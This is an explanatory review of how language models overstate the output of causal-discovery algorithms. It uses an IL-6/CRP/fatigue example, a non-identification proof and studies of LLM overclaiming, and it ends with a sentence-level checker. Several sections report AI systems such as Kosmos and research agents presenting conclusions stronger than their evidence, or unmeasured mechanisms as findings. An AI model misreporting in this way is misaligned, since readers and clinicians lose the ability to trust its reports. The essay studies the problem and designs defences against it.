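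In text summarisation, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) separates intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent the source, from extrinsic ones, which add material that the source doesn't contain. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that an extrinsic hallucination isn't necessarily wrong, because the source can neither support nor contradict it. Checking whether a narrative agrees with the causal-discovery output is therefore separate from checking whether it is true.

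We call an added mechanism hallucinated when the narrative presents it as a finding of the analysis, even if the mechanism is true. Sentence 3 contains a hallucinated mechanism because readers can't tell from it that STAT3 comes from the literature. We could keep the biology and correct the attribution by writing "Earlier studies found that IL-6 raises CRP through STAT3, which this study did not measure."

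The distinction matters even when the biology is right. A clinician who already knows about STAT3 may take sentence 3 as independent confirmation from 500 new patients, then trust sentence 4 more because the analysis seems to have got sentence 3 right.

### The same correlations, different effects

For strengthened results, we can calculate exactly how much the output leaves open. Suppose the relations are linear, every variable has a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between IL-6 and fatigue is exactly 0.30, as all three graphs imply. The total effect of one variable on another is the average change in the second when someone raises the first by one unit. Maathuis and Nandy (2015), in *A review of some recent advances in causal inference*, calculate this effect in linear models by multiplying the weights along each directed path from cause to outcome and adding the products. If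 there is no directed path, the effect is zero. In these graphs no variable has more than one direct cause, so the weight on each arrow equals the correlation between the variables it connects.

| Graph | Effect of IL-6 on fatigue | Effect of CRP on fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| IL-6 → CRP → fatigue | 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 | 0.50 |
| IL-6 ← CRP → fatigue | 0 | 0.50 |
| IL-6 ← CRP ← fatigue | 0 | 0 |

A drug that lowers IL-6 by one standard deviation would lower fatigue by 0.30 standard deviations if the first graph is right, but would not change fatigue if either of the other two is. The correlations are identical under all three graphs, so a reader can't tell from the output whether sentence 6 is good advice. An ordinary regression of fatigue on IL-6 doesn't help either, because its slope is 0.30 whichever graph is true.

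Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2009), in *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data*, proposed reporting the full set of possible effects, one for each graph. They wanted to help biologists decide which genes to test first for an influence on vitamin B₂ production in a bacterium. If every value in the set is positive, the effect must be positive. The smallest absolute value is a lower bound on the effect's size. Here that bound is zero for both IL-6 and CRP, but a one-unit rise in IL-6 raises fatigue by at most 0.30.

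CRP causes fatigue in two of the three graphs. Concluding from this that CRP probably causes fatigue treats the graphs as about equally likely, which is an assumption about the world that the correlations don't test. The same assumption underlies an example from Maathuis and Nandy, who note that if six graphs gave an effect of 1 and a seventh gave −1, we would guess that the effect is positive.

An openly stated assumption can settle arrow directions that the data can't. *Interpreting and using CPDAGs with background knowledge* (Perković, Kalisch and Maathuis, 2017) shows how known directions reduce the set of graphs and the number of possible effects. If we accept from physiology that IL-6 raises CRP, the second arrow follows because CRP can't be a collider. The effects are then 0.30 and 0.50. *Causal inference and causal explanation with background knowledge* (Meek, 2013) gives the general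 rules for such inferences.

Sentence 2 is then a premise, and "CRP causes fatigue" follows from that premise and the data. The conclusion is still fragile because it depends on there being no edge between IL-6 and fatigue. If a weak direct link exists, the collider argument no longer applies and the direction of the second edge is again undetermined.

### McCormick's argument

McCormick (2026), in *Position*, generalises the problem from graphs to mechanisms. The compatible set, M(P), contains every mechanism that would produce the observed distribution P, where a mechanism includes how the underlying quantities are measured. This set is larger than the equivalence class and contains versions of IL-6 → CRP → fatigue that involve STAT3, C/EBPβ or both, as well as versions in which a questionnaire records fatigue in different ways.

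A mechanistic query q is a concrete question about the process behind the data, such as "What would lowering IL-6 do to fatigue?" Each mechanism M implies an answer q(M). The query is identified if every mechanism in the compatible set implies the same answer, and partially identified if the answers differ but form a bounded or otherwise structured set. In the example, the effect of IL-6 on fatigue is partially identified because it is either 0 or 0.30.

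McCormick argues that language models tend to turn such a set into one fluent story, and calls this narrative collapse. Listing several factors doesn't necessarily avoid it. "Inflammation, poor sleep and stress may all contribute" names three causes but doesn't specify which explanations exclude each other or what evidence would decide between them. Conversation can make the problem worse, because a model that has asserted a mechanism in one reply may elaborate on it in the next.

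Proposition 3 of the paper shows what a single answer costs. Suppose two mechanisms in the compatible set, M₁ and M₂, give different answers, a₁ and a₂. Then for any rule that turns the dataset D into one answer â(D), the probability of error in the worst case is at least one half:

max over M in M(P) of Pr(â(D) ≠ q(M)) ≥ 1/2.

The proof takes five steps:

1. M₁ and M₂ produce the same distribution of data, so any given dataset is equally likely under both.
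2. The rule sees only the data. It therefore answers a₁ with the same probability, p₁, whichever mechanism is true, and likewise answers a₂ with probability p₂.
3. It can't give both answers at once, so p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1.
4. If M₁ is true, the rule errs with probability 1 − p₁. If M₂ is true, it errs with probability 1 − p₂.
5. These two error rates add up to 2 − (p₁ + p₂), which is at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

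Tossing a fair coin between "0.30" and "0" achieves the bound, with a worst-case error of one half. A model that always answers "0.30" is never wrong if IL-6 → CRP → fatigue is true and always wrong otherwise, so its worst-case error is 1. The same reasoning gives a bound of two thirds for the question "Which of the three graphs is correct?", since three probabilities that add up to at most 1 can't all exceed one third.

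The bound is for the worst case, so it doesn't imply that language models are wrong half the time. Step 2 can also fail, because a language model can draw on the textbooks it was trained on as well as the dataset. If CRP drove IL-6 instead of the reverse, those textbooks would presumably be different. The model's answer can therefore depend on which mechanism is true, and it may well be right about IL-6 and CRP. But the evidence then comes from the literature, and the narrative should make that clear.

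McCormick proves as a corollary that the bound of one half holds at every sample size, so more data of the same kind wouldn't help, but a different kind can. *Pentraxins* reports that an antibody against the IL-6 receptor sharply lowered CRP in clinical trials. Of the three graphs, only IL-6 → CRP → fatigue predicts that. The trials studied other patients, though, and the fall in CRP doesn't show whether their fatigue improved.

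Simplicity doesn't identify the right graph either, because the usual scores (MDL, AIC and BIC) are identical for equivalent models, as Meek notes. According to McCormick, preferring a graph for some other kind of simplicity is itself an identifying assumption. The analyst should state the criterion and list the alternatives it excludes.

### Peas without their pedigree

McCormick illustrates the argument with a simulation of Mendel's peas. Mendel's rules predict that crossing plants with one dominant and one recessive factor for both seed shape and seed colour will produce round-yellow, round-green, wrinkled-yellow and wrinkled-green offspring in the ratio 9:3:3:1. A rival account without inheritance, in which two weighted coins each produce the dominant trait with probability 3/4, predicts the same ratio, so counting more offspring from this cross can't distinguish the two accounts.

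In the simulation, McCormick trained small neural networks to predict offspring from the visible traits of the parents. Each of the two conditions had 60 networks, which differed only in their random seeds. The training data in one condition were 6,000 offspring from this single cross. In the other, they were 1,200 offspring from each of four kinds of cross, labeled by kind. McCormick then tested each network on a cross between a round-yellow and a wrinkled-green plant. This cross was a testcross, for which Mendel's rules give each type of offspring a probability of 1/4.

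McCormick measured disagreement by adding up the absolute differences between each network's four probabilities and the average prediction, then averaging over networks. Among networks whose test loss was within 0.01 of the best, disagreement was 0.095 without the design information and 0.029 with it. Among all 60 networks, it was 0.189 without the design information and 0.095 with it.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the second condition also included testcross data. The networks in the first condition had no wrinkled-green parents in their training data, so some of their disagreement is ordinary extrapolation error. They were also small classifiers that produced no explanations, so the simulation illustrates non-identification but doesn't test language models.

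Ensembles and calibration do not by themselves solve the problem. Without design information, the near-optimal networks on average gave round-yellow offspring a probability of nearly one half, when the correct value was one quarter. By the same measure as before, their average prediction was nearly 0.5 away from the truth, about five times the disagreement among them, so an analyst who took their agreement as a sign of accuracy would have been badly misled. A model can also give well-calibrated predictions of fatigue from IL-6 under all three graphs, so good calibration doesn't show what a drug would do.

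### How much the argument asks for

McCormick accepts that useful science often proceeds without full identification, and thinks that partial evidence can rule out explanations, bound effects and justify provisional action. If the effect could be either 0 or 0.30, that might be a good reason to run a trial of an IL-6 blocker for fatigue, but a poor reason to prescribe one. But a writer who claims to have found a mechanism should either state the assumptions that identify it or report the alternatives that remain. McCormick proposes "mechanism cards" and "multiplicity statements" for this purpose.

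People also overstate their results. *Watch your language*, a study of veterinary research, cites a review of 60 cohort and other longitudinal studies in human medicine, of which 48% used causal language consistently and another 20% inconsistently. Some of that wording may have been justified, but these figures mean we should compare language models with real human authors rather than perfect ones. McCormick accepts that scientists also converge on a single story, and sees the new danger as the speed and scale at which language models can produce such stories.

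McCormick argues that if a workflow requires one answer when the mechanisms compatible with the data imply different ones, the data can't guarantee that the answer is right. McCormick doesn't estimate how often language models give such answers, but expects the rate to vary with the model, prompt, interface, task and users.

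## How often generated interpretations go beyond the evidence

No large study seems to have measured how often language models make unsupported claims when they explain the output of causal-discovery algorithms such as PC and FCI. The closest task is in *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning for data-science agents, where a language model turns a known causal graph into a short story. The model must express every direct edge without adding "unsupported extra direct causes", and an auditor then checks the story for such additions. Explaining a CPDAG or a PAG is harder because the writer also has to describe edges whose direction is undetermined.

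Existing measurements come from related tasks, in which systems interpret their own analyses or models explain lists of genes, judge causal relationships between pairs of variables, or summarise the literature. Each task resembles part of explaining a causal graph, but the error rates don't carry over directly.

### Interpreting an analysis

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that receives a dataset and a research objective, then spends up to 12 hours analysing data, searching the literature and forming hypotheses. The system's reports cite code or a paper for every statement. Expert scientists judged the accuracy of 102 statements from three reports without seeing the code or papers behind them. They found 79.4% of the statements accurate, but accuracy varied widely by type of statement.

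| Type of statement | Accurate | Share | 95% interval (Wilson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74% to 92% |
| Literature review | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64% to 92% |
| Interpretation or synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36% to 77% |

Mitchener and colleagues give only percentages, but these are the only counts that fit all of them. The interpretation figure, the most relevant one here, therefore rests on 19 statements. Fisher's exact test comparing it with the data-analysis figure gives a p-value of about 0.02, so the difference is probably not due to chance. However, the test assumes the statements are independent, and they all come from the same three reports.

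The experts tried to reproduce the data analysis results themselves, but for interpretation they assumed that the reported results were correct and judged only whether the conclusion was a reasonable inference from them. The 57.9% is therefore how often Kosmos's conclusions would be reasonable if those results were correct.

One rejected statement concerned membrane lipids in mouse brains. The share of these lipids that contained polyunsaturated fatty acids was 0.310 in cooled mice, 0.300 in mice kept warm, and 0.306 in controls. Kosmos added a mechanism to this small difference, concluding that the shift "implicates compositional remodeling" as a way of adapting to cold. The expert objected that the controls lay between the other two groups and that such a small change might do nothing to preserve membrane function.

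The experts did accept some interpretations. In the same experiment, two metabolites rose together only in the cooled mice, and Kosmos attributed this to temperature rather than to the activation of certain neurons. Both groups had these neurons activated but only one had cooled down, so the design had already ruled out activation alone as the explanation. Observational data rarely allow such a comparison.

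One of the system's main discoveries came from the same mice. Cells can make nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, from scratch (de novo synthesis) or from recycled parts (salvage). In the cooled brains, several recycled parts had become scarcer and several finished nucleotides more abundant. Kosmos then found no strong correlation between the finished nucleotides and the raw materials for de novo synthesis, and concluded that salvage had increased.

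The dataset can't establish the conclusion about de novo synthesis, because it contains only the amount of each substance at one moment. An amount can rise because cells make more of a substance or because they use less of it, and distinguishing these requires measuring flux, the rate at which material moves through a pathway. The absence of a strong correlation is also weak evidence with so few animals. Even if Kosmos used all 17 mice, a correlation would need to exceed about 0.48 to be significant at the 5% level. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that the conclusion isn't definitive.

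They still count the run as a success, because the researchers who ran the experiment had reached the same mechanistic conclusion. This agreement is good evidence that Kosmos can reproduce expert reasoning, but much weaker evidence for the mechanism, since the experts and Kosmos interpreted the same data.

A second discovery shows how replication can leave a mechanism untested. In ageing mice, certain neurons had lower expression of genes for flippases, proteins that keep a lipid called phosphatidylserine on the inside of the cell membrane. Immune cells in the brain had higher expression of genes for engulfing other cells. Kosmos proposed that the lipid moves to the outside of the neurons and marks them for removal. Mitchener and colleagues found similar changes in expression in another mouse dataset and in human tissue, and write that the discovery "establishes a novel mechanism". But all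 these datasets measure RNA, which can't show where a lipid sits in a membrane. The replications therefore support the changes in gene expression, but not the proposed movement of the lipid that connects them.

Kosmos resembles a causal narrator because it explains statistical results in biological language. It also chooses its own analyses, and its objectives often explicitly include finding mechanisms, which probably encourages it to propose them. Independent evaluators found its claims "excessively strong", according to Mitchener and colleagues, who have no comparable accuracy figure for scientists interpreting the same results.

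### True of the genes, or supported by the list

Genomics has a longer record of such tests. A typical experiment yields a list of genes that became more or less active, and researchers want to know what the genes have in common. In *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to name the function shared by the genes in each list, justify the name in a short essay, and state its confidence.

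Four scientists reviewed 403 sentences from the essays on 20 experimental gene sets. They counted a sentence as verified only if they found evidence in the literature for every fact in it, and 354 (88%) passed. Fifteen assigned a gene the wrong function, such as one that described WDTC1 as involved in controlling cell division and cell death. The remaining 34 were speculation, such as a remark that the protein REN "may be affected by vesicular trafficking processes".

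This result is reassuring about whether the sentences were true, but the reviewers didn't test whether the gene list supported each one. Even the hallucinated STAT3 mechanism in the constructed narrative would meet their standard.

Hu and colleagues came closer to testing whether the evidence supported the models' interpretations when they gave the models sets of genes drawn at random, which have no shared function to find. GPT-4 returned zero confidence for 87% of these sets and proposed names for the other 13%, while Gemini Pro and Mixtral Instruct were often confident. The researchers had told the models to answer "System of unrelated proteins" when they had no confidence. GPT-4 also gave this answer for more than half of the 300 experimental gene sets, so a model can decline to explain when the instructions include that option, which a request to "explain how these variables affect each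 other" does not.

A separate GPT-4 system added citations to the essays. Of 489 citations, 106 (22%) did not clearly support their sentences, although the reviewers checked only titles and abstracts.

The measured error rate depends heavily on how strictly reviewers define an error. *Gene Set Summarization Using Large Language Models*, an earlier study of GPT-3.5, found no true hallucinations among the terms it examined. But it accepted any term that described at least one gene in the set, which is a weak test of whether the term describes the set as a whole.

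No one seems to have repeated the 403-sentence review with newer models. In *An embedding-based framework enables statistical testing of gene-set function hypotheses*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that the confidence scores models give these hypotheses depend on the prompt and are not calibrated for statistical decisions. They instead compare numerical representations of gene descriptions with the proposed function. In their tests, this separated meaningful hypotheses from noise better than the models' own confidence scores did. Another system, *GeneAgent*, checks its claims against biological databases.

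The clearest later test of support is *PathGround* (Ye, 2026). It asked GPT-4.1 for three to five biological pathways, with a one-sentence reason, for each of 229 gene sets with a known composition. A claim counted as supported if at least three of the genes belonged to the pathway and the overlap was either statistically significant or at least 8% of the list. GPT-4.1 named a real pathway in 96.7% of its claims, but the genes supported only 70.8% of the claims. When real pathways were drawn at random instead, the genes supported 4.8% of them.

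In one case, the list contained 15 genes from the TCA cycle, which releases energy from nutrients, and three associated with interferon, an immune signal. GPT-4.1 named "Interferon Signaling", although only two of the genes belong to that pathway. A biologist could easily believe this answer, because the pathway exists and the list contains a few well-known immune genes.

Cautious phrases such as "involved in" were about as common in the reasons for unsupported claims (93.8%) as in those for supported ones (91.2%), so readers could not tell from such phrases which claims lacked support. Only 1.3% of the reasons plainly claimed activation or causation, though Ye's word list would miss subtler claims. More than a quarter of the model's claims lacked support even though its language was largely cautious. Forbidding causal language, as Coser did in ELISA, may therefore make a report sound more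 careful without making its content better supported.

Some of the unsupported claims may reflect differences between databases. Support was 79.4% for sets from the KEGG database but 58.8% for sets from Reactome, which divides biology into narrower processes with longer names. Ye also found that changing the order of the genes often changed the answer. In 60 such cases, GPT-4.1 returned the same set of pathways only 27% of the time. Because the gene lists are synthetic and contain no causal information, the study measures how often a model reads a familiar process into weak evidence, but it can't measure how often a model misreads an arrow in a causal graph.

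### Indirect and reversed causes

When a graph does not settle the direction of an edge, a language model that supplies one has to rely on background knowledge about the variables. Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, tested this knowledge in 12 open-weight models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They asked each model whether A directly causes B, for pairs of variables from six published causal graphs, and had it rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The prompts gave variable names, and sometimes definitions or worked examples, but no data. The test used five prompt styles and about 2.5 million questions in total.

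| Relation in the published graph | Questions | Wrongly called a direct cause | Share of these errors with stated confidence of 80 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A affects B only through other variables | 161,520 | 40.0% | 80.8% |
| B directly causes A | 29,559 | 36.0% | 84.6% |
| Any other pair without a direct edge | 2,256,303 | 28.2% | 78.4% |

If the true graph were IL-6 → CRP → fatigue, a model would make the first error by calling IL-6 a direct cause of fatigue and the second by calling CRP a cause of IL-6. Both errors misstate a relation that exists. As a baseline, the last row shows that the models also reported direct causes in more than a quarter of the remaining pairs. They overpredict causes in general, and do so more when the variables are related in some other way.

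Stated confidence was a poor guide to errors because the models tended to be more confident in their wrong answers than in their correct ones. AUROC measures how often a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, and a good score should be well above 0.5. Averaged over the six graphs, it was 0.36 for the smaller models and 0.45 for the larger ones. Agreement between answers to different prompts was a better guide, at 0.66 and 0.77, but Kumar and colleagues could not establish a statistically significant advantage with only six graphs.

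The overall percentages mostly reflect one graph, which has 186 variables and accounts for roughly five-sixths of the questions. All its variables have code-like names, and the models may do better with familiar names such as IL-6 and CRP. But the pattern isn't limited to that graph, since indirect relations had a higher error rate than the baseline in all six graphs, and reversed relations did in five.

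A model asked about each direction separately can answer yes to both, so Kumar and colleagues gave four of the models a choice between A → B, B → A and no direct edge. The effect varied widely. Averaged over four graphs, the share of true edges that Llama 3.3 70B found rose from 8% to 80%, but it added so many false edges that its graphs became less accurate overall. On the largest graph, it chose a direction for 91% of the pairs that had no edge, compared with 13% for the smaller Phi-4.

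A causal narrator starts from a graph, which these models lacked, so the study is more relevant to the edges that a graph leaves undirected and to plausibility reviews like the one in Causal-Copilot. Some errors may be differences of opinion, because whether an effect is direct depends on which intermediate steps the experts included, and each published graph represents only one set of choices. The results also don't cover the leading commercial models.

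### Causes in data that show none

In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave language models a version of a psychology experiment in which people see a series of patients, some of whom took a medicine and some of whom recovered. In all 1,000 scenarios, recovery was equally common with and without the medicine, so the data showed no sign of an effect. For each scenario, the models saw a list of 20 to 100 patients and rated the medicine's effectiveness from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective).

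| Model | Mean rating | Share of ratings that were 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

Ratings were no lower for invented diseases and medicines than for real ones, so recall of real drugs' effects can't fully explain them. The models seem to have relied on a general assumption that medicines have some effect and given the counts too little weight.

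Carro and colleagues treat any rating above 0 as an illusion of causality, which is rather strict. Suppose a scenario has 50 patients in each group and 40% recover in both. The 95% interval for the difference in recovery runs from about −19 to 19 percentage points, so a small benefit remains possible, but a small harm is equally possible, and such data don't justify a rating of 76. Carro and colleagues note that models may avoid extreme answers, so the scale itself may also have raised the scores. The study had no human comparison group, and all three models date from 2024.

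An earlier paper, *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2024), gave the same three models a task closer to narration, writing newspaper headlines for 100 abstracts about spurious correlations, such as one between UFO sightings in Utah and US patents. GPT-4o mini framed 35% of them as causal and Gemini 1.5 Pro 34%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, close to the 22% that an earlier study had found in press releases written by people. When the prompt presented the relation as causal from the start, all three models wrote more causal headlines, and GPT-4o mini's rate rose by 17%. A project description such as "a study of how inflammation causes fatigue" could have the same effect on an explanation. However, the prompt also asked for catchy headlines, which encourages exaggeration in a way that a request for a clinical report wouldn't.

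*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used more demanding data. Its benchmark, CausalPitfalls, has 75 datasets and 75 questions on 15 common problems in causal inference, including hidden confounding, mediation and the direction of an effect. Ten models answered either directly from the data or after writing and running code, and a separate model scored the answers against a rubric. The best model, o4-mini, earned 40.7% of the points without code and 43.0% with it.

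Scores were especially low for causal discovery, where the models had to infer the direction of effects and deal with uncertainty about the graph. No model earned more than 37% of the points. Running code raised GPT-4.1's score there from 16% to 24% but lowered o4-mini's from 37% to 27%. Correct calculations therefore do not guarantee that a model will draw the right causal conclusion.

Scores also depended heavily on how many hints the question included. The easiest versions named the confounder and included an instruction to adjust for it, while the hardest had no hints. Without code, o4-mini's score fell from 61% on the easiest versions to 18% on the hardest. A clinician who asks for an explanation of a graph will rarely know which hints to include.

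In one illustration, Du and colleagues gave three models data on a drink that was beneficial in some versions and harmful in others, and was called either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the drink by its name in all four combinations, so they were right in only two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also got two right, but by calling the drink beneficial every time. Variable names such as IL-6 and CRP usually suggest the correct biology, so it could take a long time to notice that a model was ignoring the data.

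In a second example, Du and colleagues tested language models on real figures for research grants in the Netherlands. All the models attributed the differences between men and women to gender bias or to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the total disappears or reverses within subgroups. A proper analysis supported neither explanation, and the differences could be random variation.

CausalPitfalls scores are shares of rubric points, so a score of 43% doesn't mean that 57% of the conclusions were false. An answer could lose points for omitting a confidence interval. When statisticians graded 150 answers by hand, their scores differed from the automatic ones by an average of 11% of the maximum. The overall results still hold at that margin, but models with similar scores can't be ranked reliably. Most of the ten models were well behind the best available in late 2026.

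### Conclusions stronger than their sources

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined the most recent models, in systems that search the literature and write a report with citations. It calls a claim "smoothed" when some of the cited evidence supports it but the claim as a whole is stronger or broader than the evidence allows.

Their method, SmoothScore, first extracts a report's main conclusions. For each one, a support agent searches the cited documents for evidence in favour and a skeptic agent searches for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A language model then compares the conclusion with this evidence and scores it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. Singha Roy and colleagues regard a score of 3 or more as materially misleading and 4 or more as severe. The table shows the results for ResearcherBench, the largest of their four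 question sets, with roughly 400 to 450 conclusions per system.

| System | Mean score | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 with web search | 1.93 | 27% | 2% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 with web search | 1.95 | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 2.36 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST | 2.50 | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 2.52 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 2.57 | 61% | 7% |
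| Gemini Deep Research | 3.27 | 93% | 35% |

Overstatement rates varied threefold between systems, so no single figure applies to all language models. Even the best systems overstated about a quarter of their conclusions, though these overstatements were rarely severe.

The exact shares depend on a fairly subjective judgement. Two annotators scored 73 of the claims. Their scores were identical for 58% of these claims and within one point for 96%. Of the claims that the automatic judge scored 3 or higher, one annotator agreed on only 62%. The ranking of the systems is probably more reliable than the percentages.

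Singha Roy and colleagues describe three recurring patterns that could also occur in causal narratives. In unsupported composition, a system combines separately supported findings into a conclusion that nobody tested. For example, it might combine a link between IL-6 and CRP, a link between CRP and fatigue, and a textbook mechanism to claim that treatment will work. In scope expansion, it drops the conditions under which a result holds, as when a finding about 500 people becomes a statement about patients in general. In premature closure, it treats an open question as settled, for instance by saying that a method "fundamentally resolves" a problem that it only reduces.

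Smoothing was also more pronounced for certain questions, such as which of two approaches is more promising. That question presupposes that one of them is, and the systems tended to drop qualifications to justify a choice. Asking a model which variable drives fatigue similarly presupposes that one does, which could lead the model to drop qualifications too.

Part of the problem was that the systems rarely opened the pages they cited. On ResearcherBench, Luna opened only 19% of them and Sonnet 5 only 2%, relying otherwise on search excerpts. Singha Roy and colleagues supplied the full documents and told the systems to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. On the questions used for this comparison, the share of claims scoring 3 or more fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Supplying only the documents or only the instructions had a much smaller effect.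 For a model explaining causal-discovery results, the equivalent of the full documents would be the complete output, including edge marks, intervals and sample size. Telling the model to be careful can't help much if the prompt leaves these out.

SmoothScore covers only literature syntheses, where the evidence is text. Whether the same systems would overstate what a graph shows as often is unknown. A graph is shorter and more precise than a set of papers, which should help, but the meaning of a circle mark is less obvious than that of a written caveat.

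### Which claims fail most

The rates in these studies range from a few per cent to more than 90%, largely because each study counts something different. Comparisons within one study are more informative. In Kosmos, 42% of interpretations failed, compared with 15% of data-analysis statements.

A larger benchmark supports the same conclusion. In *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models descriptive, causal, mechanistic and predictive questions about scientific datasets. GPT-5.4, the best model overall on open-ended questions, answered 95% of the descriptive ones correctly, 53% of the causal ones and 47% of the mechanistic ones. Its mechanistic score was 83% when it could choose from a list of answers, so it could often recognise a correct answer that it failed to produce. The 47% is more relevant here because a narrative is also open-ended. However,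 GPT-5.4 did even worse on prediction (35%), which requires no causal claim, so some of the decline must come from harder calculations.

Restated results are therefore probably the safest kind of statement, although they still need checking. One refuted Kosmos statement reported a strong correlation that disappeared on reanalysis, apparently because the system had mixed up the values for some mice. A language model that only copies a correlation from its prompt has fewer chances to make such an error.

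It is unclear whether strengthened results or added mechanisms fail more often, because no study compares the two in the same texts. Kumar and colleagues measured errors of direction and directness, while Hu and colleagues measured whether biological statements were true. The answer also depends on whether a mechanism that is true but was not measured counts as a failure, since most of GPT-4's statements about genes were true. None of the studies gives a separate error rate for recommendations, where a mistake is most likely to reach a patient.

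## Checking each sentence against the graph and the numbers

Finding the unsupported claims in these studies took expert readers, literature searches or a second language model. Claims about a causal graph are easier to check because the output is short and every mark has a fixed meaning. Once a program has the claims from a sentence, it can check most of them by looking them up in the output.

### The procedure

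The checker needs a stored copy of the causal-discovery output that the language model can't edit. The copy should include the algorithm, the variables, the marks on every edge, the pairs without an edge, the correlations with their intervals, and the sample size. The check has six steps.

1. Split the narrative into single claims.
2. Turn each claim into a record with six fields: cause, effect, direction (given or not), directness (direct, indirect or unstated), number, and strength of wording ("is linked to", "may cause", "causes"). If the claim gives no direction, the first two fields just hold the two variables.
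3. If the record names anything outside the list of variables, label the claim "not addressed".
4. Otherwise, test the claim in every graph that fits the output. Label it "supported" if it holds in all of them, "contradicted" if it holds in none, and "not addressed" if it holds in some.
5. If the record contains a number, compare it with the stored value of the same quantity. A difference larger than rounding makes the claim "contradicted".
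6. Return each claim that isn't supported to the language model, with its label and the relevant line of the output. Check the new version from step 1, and after a fixed number of rounds pass any remaining problems to a person.

With many variables there may be too many graphs to list, but the edge marks often show whether a claim is supported. For example, a CPDAG supports "A directly causes B" only if it contains the arrow A → B. A hedged claim such as "CRP may cause fatigue" has to hold in only one of the graphs, provided that the narrative also mentions the alternatives.

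The constructed narrative about IL-6, CRP and fatigue produces these records:

| Claim | Record | Graphs in which it holds | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | IL-6 and CRP, no direction, r = 0.60 | 3 of 3 | Supported |
| 2 | IL-6 → CRP | 1 of 3 | Not addressed |
| 3 | IL-6 → CRP through STAT3 | STAT3 is not in the data | Not addressed |
| 4a | CRP → fatigue | 2 of 3 | Not addressed |
| 4b | CRP → fatigue across the blood-brain barrier | The barrier is not in the data | Not addressed |
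| 5 | IL-6 → fatigue, only through CRP | 1 of 3 | Not addressed |
| 6 | Lower IL-6 → less fatigue | 1 of 3 | Not addressed |

None of the seven claims contradicts the output, so a checker that looked only for contradictions would pass the whole narrative. If the stored output were the collider graph, IL-6 → CRP ← fatigue, it would support claim 2 and contradict claim 4a.

### Three measures

Three measures summarise the result. The first is the share of claims that the output supports. The second is the share of the graph's edges that a supported claim reports. The third is the share of arrows that the narrative puts on edges the output leaves undirected, out of all the arrows it puts on edges of the graph. Each arrow counts once, even though claims 3 and 4b reuse the arrows in claims 2 and 4a.

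A revised narrative might read: "IL-6 and CRP are linked (r = 0.60), and so are CRP and fatigue (r = 0.50). The data do not determine the direction of either link. The analysis found no direct link between IL-6 and fatigue." The table compares this version with the original and with sentence 1 alone.

| Measure | Original narrative | Sentence 1 alone | Revised narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims supported | 1 of 7 (14%) | 1 of 1 (100%) | All |
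| Share of edges reported | 1 of 2 (50%) | 1 of 2 (50%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| Share of directional claims made about undirected edges | 2 of 2 (100%) | No directional claims | No directional claims |

The second measure, coverage, is needed because a language model can reach 100% on the first by deleting nearly everything. Coverage should count only correct reports of an edge. If "CRP causes fatigue" counted as a report of the second edge, the original narrative would score 100% for coverage despite getting that edge wrong. The third measure misses claims 5 and 6, which give a direction to IL-6 and fatigue even though the graph has no edge between them.

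### What the rules miss

Rules like these reliably catch invented edges, unsupported arrows and miscopied correlations, as long as the records are right. For numbers, the program also has to check which quantity the sentence describes, because a text search only checks that the figure appears in the records. If the recorded correlation between IL-6 and CRP is 0.60, a text search would pass "IL-6 explains 60% of the variation in CRP", even though that correlation corresponds to 36% of the variation. It would also pass a bootstrap frequency of 0.95 that the narrative presents as a 95% chance.

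Claims about absent edges also need an extra rule. "IL-6 has no direct effect on fatigue" holds in all three graphs, so step 4 marks it as supported, but the confidence interval does not rule out a weak effect. The checker should accept only "the analysis found no direct link".

Checking sentences one at a time can miss some implications. A heading such as "From inflammation to fatigue" implies a direction for the whole graph, even if every sentence below it is carefully worded. The program can also easily lose the reason for a claim when it splits a sentence. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* (Galitsky, 2026) focuses on cases where a claim may be true but its explanation is faulty. To catch these, the checker needs to record whatever follows "because" separately.

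Finally, the check compares the narrative only with the output, so it can't catch errors in the output itself. With only 50 people, the example produced two arrows that were artefacts of low power. A narrative that reported both would still pass.

### Missing edges and extra effects

The data-science benchmark *CausalDS* uses a similar loop to create stories for testing models. A model under test reads a story, for example about irrigation and soil erosion, works out the causal graph, and answers questions about it, often with the help of a dataset. To create each story, a language model writes it from a known graph, and the same model then checks it against the graph in a separate step. A missing variable, a missing edge or a reversed direction counts as a violation, and the model has to revise the story. An extra direct effect produces only a warning.

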